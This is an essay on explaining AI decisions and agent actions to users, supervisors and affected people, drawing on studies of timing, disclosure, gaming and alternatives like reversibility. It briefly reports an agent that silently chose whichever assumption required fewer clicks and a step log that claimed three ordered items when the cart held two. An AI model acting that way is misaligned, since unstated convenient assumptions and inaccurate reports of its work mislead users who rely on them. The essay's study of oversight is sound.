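| Steps taken | Find where a fault began; on request | Check the few steps that shaped the result; full trace on request | Find out which organisation supplied the data |
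| Reasons for this result | Test the recommendation against the data beside it | See where they would have chosen differently | Decide whether to appeal or correct the file |
| Uncertainty | Look first at the doubtful item | Confirm or replace the agent's assumptions | Supply what is missing |
| Known limits | Take over the kinds of case the system handles badly | Decide what not to delegate | Ask for another route, such as a person |
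| Next action | Stop it in time | Approve anything they can't undo | Object before the decision takes effect |
| Role of any human | Know whether anyone else will check | Know that nobody has checked yet | Know whether a person decided, and who can reverse it |

The case for showing input data is strongest, because all three groups can compare it with information the system lacks. The bank employee can open the second payslip, the communications manager may remember that the launch has moved, and the applicant knows that she paid her phone bill.

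Users who check an answer need to see the data in the form the system used. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work of web agents, gives the example of an agent that sorts results by price and filters them by location. A user who follows the agent's link may see the page without these settings, and then has to rebuild the search before checking the answer.

Users also need to know what an agent left out. One participant in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues could check particular facts, but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly. The researchers suggest that displays could summarise dead ends and distinguish information the agent didn't find from information that contradicts the user's requirements.

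An agent should state its assumptions near the top of its report, because they can be arbitrary and users can quickly correct them if they know about them. In the same studies, the agent consistently assumed that a family lived in Washington State when it looked up prices for a children's museum, but that they lived elsewhere when it looked up prices for an aquarium. The museum listed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's site required visitors to tick a box to claim residency. The agent seems to have made whichever assumption required fewer clicks.

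A list of steps can mislead users because it may not match the result. One participant asked the agent to order a pizza and added two side dishes. The log listed three items, and the participant believed it, but the shopping cart contained only two. A picture of the final cart would have been quicker to take in than the log and harder to misread.

A person affected by a decision needs to see even fewer of the steps. An applicant has little use for the order in which software opened her documents, but she needs to know who supplied a false entry.

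Reasons should come with the facts that people need to act on them, even though people may prefer the reasons alone. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier driving experiment by Koo and colleagues, in which drivers felt most positive when the car explained only why it was acting. However, they drove most safely when it explained both why and how it was acting, and least safely when it explained only how.

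Rules are more useful to supervisors during training than during a shift, when they may have forty files to confirm. The same is true of known limits, but delegating users rarely get training, so they need to see the limits before they hand over a task. If an agent often misreads scanned tables, a warning after the task comes too late to save the work.

Any human's role in the process is easy to forget because it isn't part of the software. A supervisor who thinks that a colleague will check the file later may look less closely, and the colleague may reason the same way. The human's role can also determine which legal rights an affected person has.

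### Before or after acting?

An explanation before an action gives people a chance to stop it. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that announces a turn, so that the driver can take the wheel if the car has missed a pedestrian. Explaining afterwards is still useful for finding out what happened, but requires a log.

Du and colleagues tested the timing of explanations with 32 people in a driving simulator. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes in a self-driving car, and each drive included three unexpected events, such as heavy traffic or a police vehicle. On one drive, the car explained nothing. On another, it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, for instance by announcing that it was slowing down because an oversized vehicle was blocking the road. On a third, it explained each action within a second after taking it. On the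 remaining drive, it gave its reason and asked for permission to act.

People rated their trust significantly higher when the car explained its actions beforehand than in each of the other three drives. On average, trust in the two drives with a plain explanation, before or after, was not significantly higher than in the drive with no explanation, so the timing seems to have mattered more than the explanation itself. Anxiety and workload did not differ significantly.

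Asking for permission did not raise trust ratings further, although Du and colleagues had expected it to. People considered the car less intelligent when it asked than when it explained and went ahead. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, asking permission came out about level with explaining beforehand and above explaining afterwards. Du and colleagues suggest that the trust questionnaire, which covers qualities such as competence and reliability, may not match what people mean by trust.

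The questions also left little to decide. If an emergency vehicle is approaching and the car asks whether to pull over, the only sensible answer is yes. This may be why asking had so little effect here, whereas trust rose in the group-chat experiment when an agent handed back control only at risky moments.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a guide to design. The events differed between drives, so a sudden lane change around a stopped truck, which the car explained afterwards, may have been more alarming than slowing down behind a wide load. The car also always acted reasonably, so the results don't show whether a warning helps people catch a mistake, and people might have trusted the car just as much if it had announced a bad turn.

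Explaining first is also not always better. In *Explaining Before or After Acting?* (2021), a social robot explained an undesirable action either before or after doing it, and explaining first did not work as the researchers expected.

*When to Explain?* (Chen, Liao and Sundar, 2024) examined when an AI that might be biased should explain itself. The 303 participants used either a biased or an unbiased system, which explained itself beforehand, afterwards or both. Explanations beforehand seemed most valuable when the system was biased, and explanations afterwards when it wasn't. With either system, getting both tended to make people feel that their trust was better calibrated, though repetition was a concern.

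Designers can't simply follow the first two findings, because anyone who knows a system is biased should fix it. Explaining at both times is more practical, but the evidence for it is limited because Chen and colleagues measured people's own judgments of how well calibrated their trust was, which can also be wrong.

An explanation given before a task can cover different things from one given later. Before starting, an agent can show its interpretation of the goal and its plan, which Jang and Sundar think is especially useful when a badly done task would have serious consequences. Problems such as pages that won't load or figures that have to be estimated only appear once the task is under way, so Jang and Sundar propose explaining uncertainty during the task or afterwards.

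In a long task, it is harder to decide when the agent should pause. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent called Pista. In an earlier study that informed its design, people liked following an agent step by step, but found very small steps tedious and very large ones hard to check. Pista therefore stops when it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. The user can edit that step and have the agent take a different path without losing the original one.

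In the product launch, an agent following this rule should pause at step 2, when it chooses between two versions of the brief, but not when it shortens a headline. An agent that asked only before irreversible actions would not pause until it was about to send the emails, after the wrong date had entered the press release. But Pista's rule works only if the agent notices both files and recognises that opening one of them is a decision.

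People also need time to read explanations. *Timing Matters*, by Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, notes that the best moment for an explanation remains unclear when people's workload varies. Seven seconds may be plenty for an idle passenger but far too little for a controller watching ten aircraft.

The best time to explain a decision to the people it affects is usually before it takes effect. An Uber driver who was warned before being suspended could have mentioned the closed road and kept working. But a driver who was cheating could have used the warning to take a few more fares, so a company may sometimes have good reason to suspend first. It should then explain the suspension immediately.

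### Showing everything, or waiting for a request

Full disclosure keeps a company from deciding, perhaps to its own advantage, what people need to know. But people rarely read everything that is disclosed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with 17 developers who oversaw their agents mostly by spot-checking and rules of thumb. If professionals don't read the whole trace of a tool they use every day, a loan applicant is unlikely to read the whole record of one decision.

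Many people would like to choose what they are shown. One participant in *Notion of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) said, "I should be able to decide how much information is provided to me." *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022), a review of earlier studies, concludes that in most cases a system should explain its result automatically and give more details on request.

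Hiding an explanation has drawbacks too. In *Less or More* (2025), 44 people watched short first-person videos and imagined they were wearing the camera. An AI then suggested something on a simulated smartwatch, such as opening a playlist, and they accepted or dismissed it. The researchers compared three kinds of explanation with no explanation. The first was ordinary text. The second was four short labels for the person's goal, activity, location and the object they were using. The third used the same labels but hid them behind a button unless the AI had low confidence in its suggestion.

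| Explanation | Extra time to decide | Acceptance of suggestions | Trust, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, always visible | 4.6 seconds | No clear change | +0.41 |
| Labels, always visible | 1.9 seconds | About 7 percentage points higher | +0.45 |
| Labels, hidden unless confidence was low | 2.7 seconds | No clear change | No significant change |

Hiding the labels saved no time compared with leaving them visible, and it made people less satisfied with the AI. Thirty of the 44 people complained about the extra effort. Shortening an explanation therefore seems a better first step than hiding it, at least when it fits on a watch. However, the higher acceptance may not be a good thing, because the AI had low confidence in half of its suggestions.

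A system that explains itself only when it is unsure also needs a good measure of how sure it is. The researchers checked 27 suggestions against human judgements of how likely each was to be right. The language model's stated confidence did not correlate significantly with these judgements (0.17). A measure that also compared several of the model's possible answers did better (0.56). With the first measure, the system would often have hidden the explanations that people most needed.

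People tend to want more explanation when a result surprises them. Penn State's *To explain or not?* describes an experiment in which 227 single people used a made-up dating site that promised five top matches and then showed two, five or ten. People who got five trusted the site without needing to know how it worked. Those who got two needed a detailed explanation. A simple one was enough for those who got ten, according to Penn State, but the abstract of the study, *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* (2026), reports that detailed explanations worked better for both groups.

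Users who ask for details only when something surprises them can miss mistakes, though. The communications manager expected to read "Press release checked and sent to 40 journalists", so she would not ask for details, and the wrong date would go uncorrected. The study measured trust and how well people felt they understood the site, so it can't show whether people ask for details when something is wrong.

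The system can therefore keep details until someone requests them, but it has to show warnings, and anything else that would give a person a reason to ask, without being prompted. The manager should see at once that the agent found brief_v3 and didn't open it, but the 48 search results can stay behind a link. A person affected by a decision should get the facts that determined it without asking, because many people don't know that they can ask.

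As people get used to a system, a designer could explain routine steps in less detail while keeping every warning about missing data, new assumptions and irreversible actions. *What Are You Doing?*, a 45-participant study of AI assistants in cars, found that people preferred a lot of detail at first and less once the assistant had proved reliable. The warnings are still needed at that stage because people stop checking after a long run of success.

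### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies can fairly object to full disclosure, because explanations can reveal how the model calculates its scores. The lender's formula for the applicant who scored 560 contains five numbers: a starting value of 505 and four weights. If five applicants with sufficiently different files compared their data and exact scores, they could work out all five numbers. Reconstructing a real model would take far more letters, but a competitor could collect them.

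A lender can give an applicant useful reasons while keeping much of its formula secret, so secrecy is a weak argument for giving no reasons, even though it is a good one against publishing the whole model. For example, the lender could write, "Without the missed payment, we would have approved your application." The applicant then knows which entry to dispute without seeing any score or weight. Under the CJEU's ruling, an authority or court can examine what the lender withholds.

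People can also use published rules to get a result they shouldn't. The lender's formula deducts two points for each percentage point of income that goes on debts. Moving a loan into a relative's name for a month gains an applicant as many points as paying it off, but only paying it off makes them a safer borrower. Rules are safest to publish when the easiest way to satisfy them is to do what the lender wants.

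Deciding what to disclose is harder in fraud detection. If Uber published the length of detour that triggers a suspension, dishonest drivers could stay just below it. Telling one driver which trip caused the suspension reveals much less, and it lets an honest driver explain the closed road. The risk of gaming is therefore usually a stronger objection to publishing rules in advance than to explaining a decision afterwards. But someone who can easily try again, such as a spammer with a thousand accounts, could learn the rule from the explanations. In that case, it may be better to show the reasons to an independent reviewer instead.

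### When an explanation is out of reach

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that explanation can fail even when both sides are honest, motivated and able to communicate perfectly. They model it as a search. The explainer has N concepts and the listener shares K of them, but neither knows which. The explainer tries one concept after another until one is familiar to the listener, and then builds from there to the idea that needs explaining. If all the explainer's concepts connect to one another, the expected number of attempts is

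N / (K + 1)

An expert with 300 concepts needs 100 attempts on average if the listener shares two of them, but ten if the listener shares 29. For the same number of shared concepts, an expert who knows more needs more attempts.

Each failure also suggests that the explainer and the listener have less in common than they hoped. If they start with no idea how much they share, the first attempt has a one in two chance of success, which falls to about one in three after one failure and about one in four after two. Suppose an explanation would be worth ten minutes of the listener's time and each attempt takes three. After two failures, another attempt is worth only two and a half minutes, less than the time it takes, so giving up is rational even if the next concept would have worked.

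The listener then has to reject the result or accept it on trust. Truong and colleagues consider trust an inferior substitute for understanding, because people can't adapt or apply knowledge that they don't understand. They also worry that people will trust language models because of explanations that sound good but are spurious. They suggest that AI systems should earn trust through a verifiable record in a particular field, much as calculators have.

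The argument is convincing for explanations of how a complex model works, but people often need much less. The applicant doesn't have to understand credit scoring to recognise a bill she paid. The argument also overstates how hard explaining is, since a human explainer can ask what the listener already knows instead of trying concepts blindly. On the other hand, it assumes that an AI has the right explanation to give, and models' accounts of themselves are often incomplete. These points favour showing people data they can check over trying to explain the whole model.

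### Alternatives to explaining more

Automating less is better than giving a fuller explanation when a failure would be serious and leave users no time to read one. But it usually worsens routine performance, so it makes little sense for a reliable system whose mistakes are easy to repair.

A milder version keeps the software's analysis but drops its recommendation. In *Can Less Be More?*, de Vries, Franke and Schrills contrast "recommend-and-defend" systems, which pick one answer and justify it, with evaluative AI, which the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023. Evaluative AI lets people test their own hypotheses and gives them feedback on each. A doctor could ask what supports or contradicts two possible diagnoses, instead of reading a case for the one the software recommends. This is meant to keep people thinking and make them less likely to accept a wrong answer.

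The first results are not encouraging. In *Keep talking and nobody decides*, Mortaga, Sieger and colleagues had 99 people judge whether social media posts contained misinformation, with the help of two chatbots. One opened with a verdict, such as that the post probably contained misinformation. The other said there were many opinions about the post and offered to help. People were right 82% of the time with the verdict and 76% without it. They sent slightly more messages to the chatbot that gave no verdict, but their trust in the two did not differ significantly.

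Mortaga and colleagues tested a weak version of evaluative AI, because people got evidence only if they asked for it. They also did not report separately how well people did when the verdict was wrong, which is when evaluative AI should help most.

De Vries and colleagues did include wrong advice when they had 11 doctors and ten medical students assess children's forearm fractures with both kinds of system. The feedback or recommendations were incorrect in a quarter of the 12 cases. The effect of changing systems did not differ significantly between doctors and students, but with 21 people the study could have missed even a large difference. Until there are better tests, evaluative AI seems most promising for experts who have time to think and several plausible answers to consider. In routine work with reliable software, a recommendation shown next to its data is probably better.

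Another option is to use a model simple enough to read. *When to Explain?* cites a 2019 paper by Cynthia Rudin that recommends using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black box ones. The lender's formula is one such model. Because the model is its own explanation, the explanation can't differ from the actual calculation, and an auditor who knows the intended rule could see that somebody had typed 70 instead of 7.

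If a short formula predicts repayment about as well as a complicated model, the lender has little reason to use the complicated one. But a formula with 200 terms is not readable just because each term is simple. A readable rule is also easier to game, and it doesn't reveal false data. No simple formula can research a market and write a press release, so this option hardly exists for AI agents.

Evidence of an agent's tested performance may be more useful than an explanation of how it works. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Is It So Hard for AI to Win User Trust?* describes two experiments, with 800 and 711 people, who predicted the outcomes of speed dates with an AI's help. Learning whether the AI's predictions had been right affected people's trust more than being able to interpret them did. Both had only modest effects on the accuracy of people's own predictions, so a track record can change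 how much people trust a system without improving their decisions much.

A track record also has to be long. If a system fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n flawless runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with a 1% failure rate would complete 300 flawless runs only about 5% of the time, so 300 flawless runs are fairly good evidence that the true rate is lower. Similar evidence for a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 flawless runs. The runs must also resemble the work the system will do next, and a new version of the model may need new tests.

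Performance data are useful to a user who is deciding whether to delegate a type of task, especially one they couldn't check themselves. People affected by a decision still need an explanation, because knowing that the software is right 98% of the time doesn't help an applicant who was wrongly refused.

Making actions easy to undo, or limiting what an agent can do, often protects users with less effort than explaining every step. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of ways to oversee computer-using agents, in which the choice of method affected how often people encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them. This is a reason to prevent such actions instead of relying on people to repair them. An agent that edits copies of files, for instance, can make hundreds of changes without explaining each one, because the user still has the originals.

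Emails can't be unsent, but software can hold them for two hours first. That would help the communications manager only if something prompted her to look in that time, such as a note that brief_v3 was still unopened.
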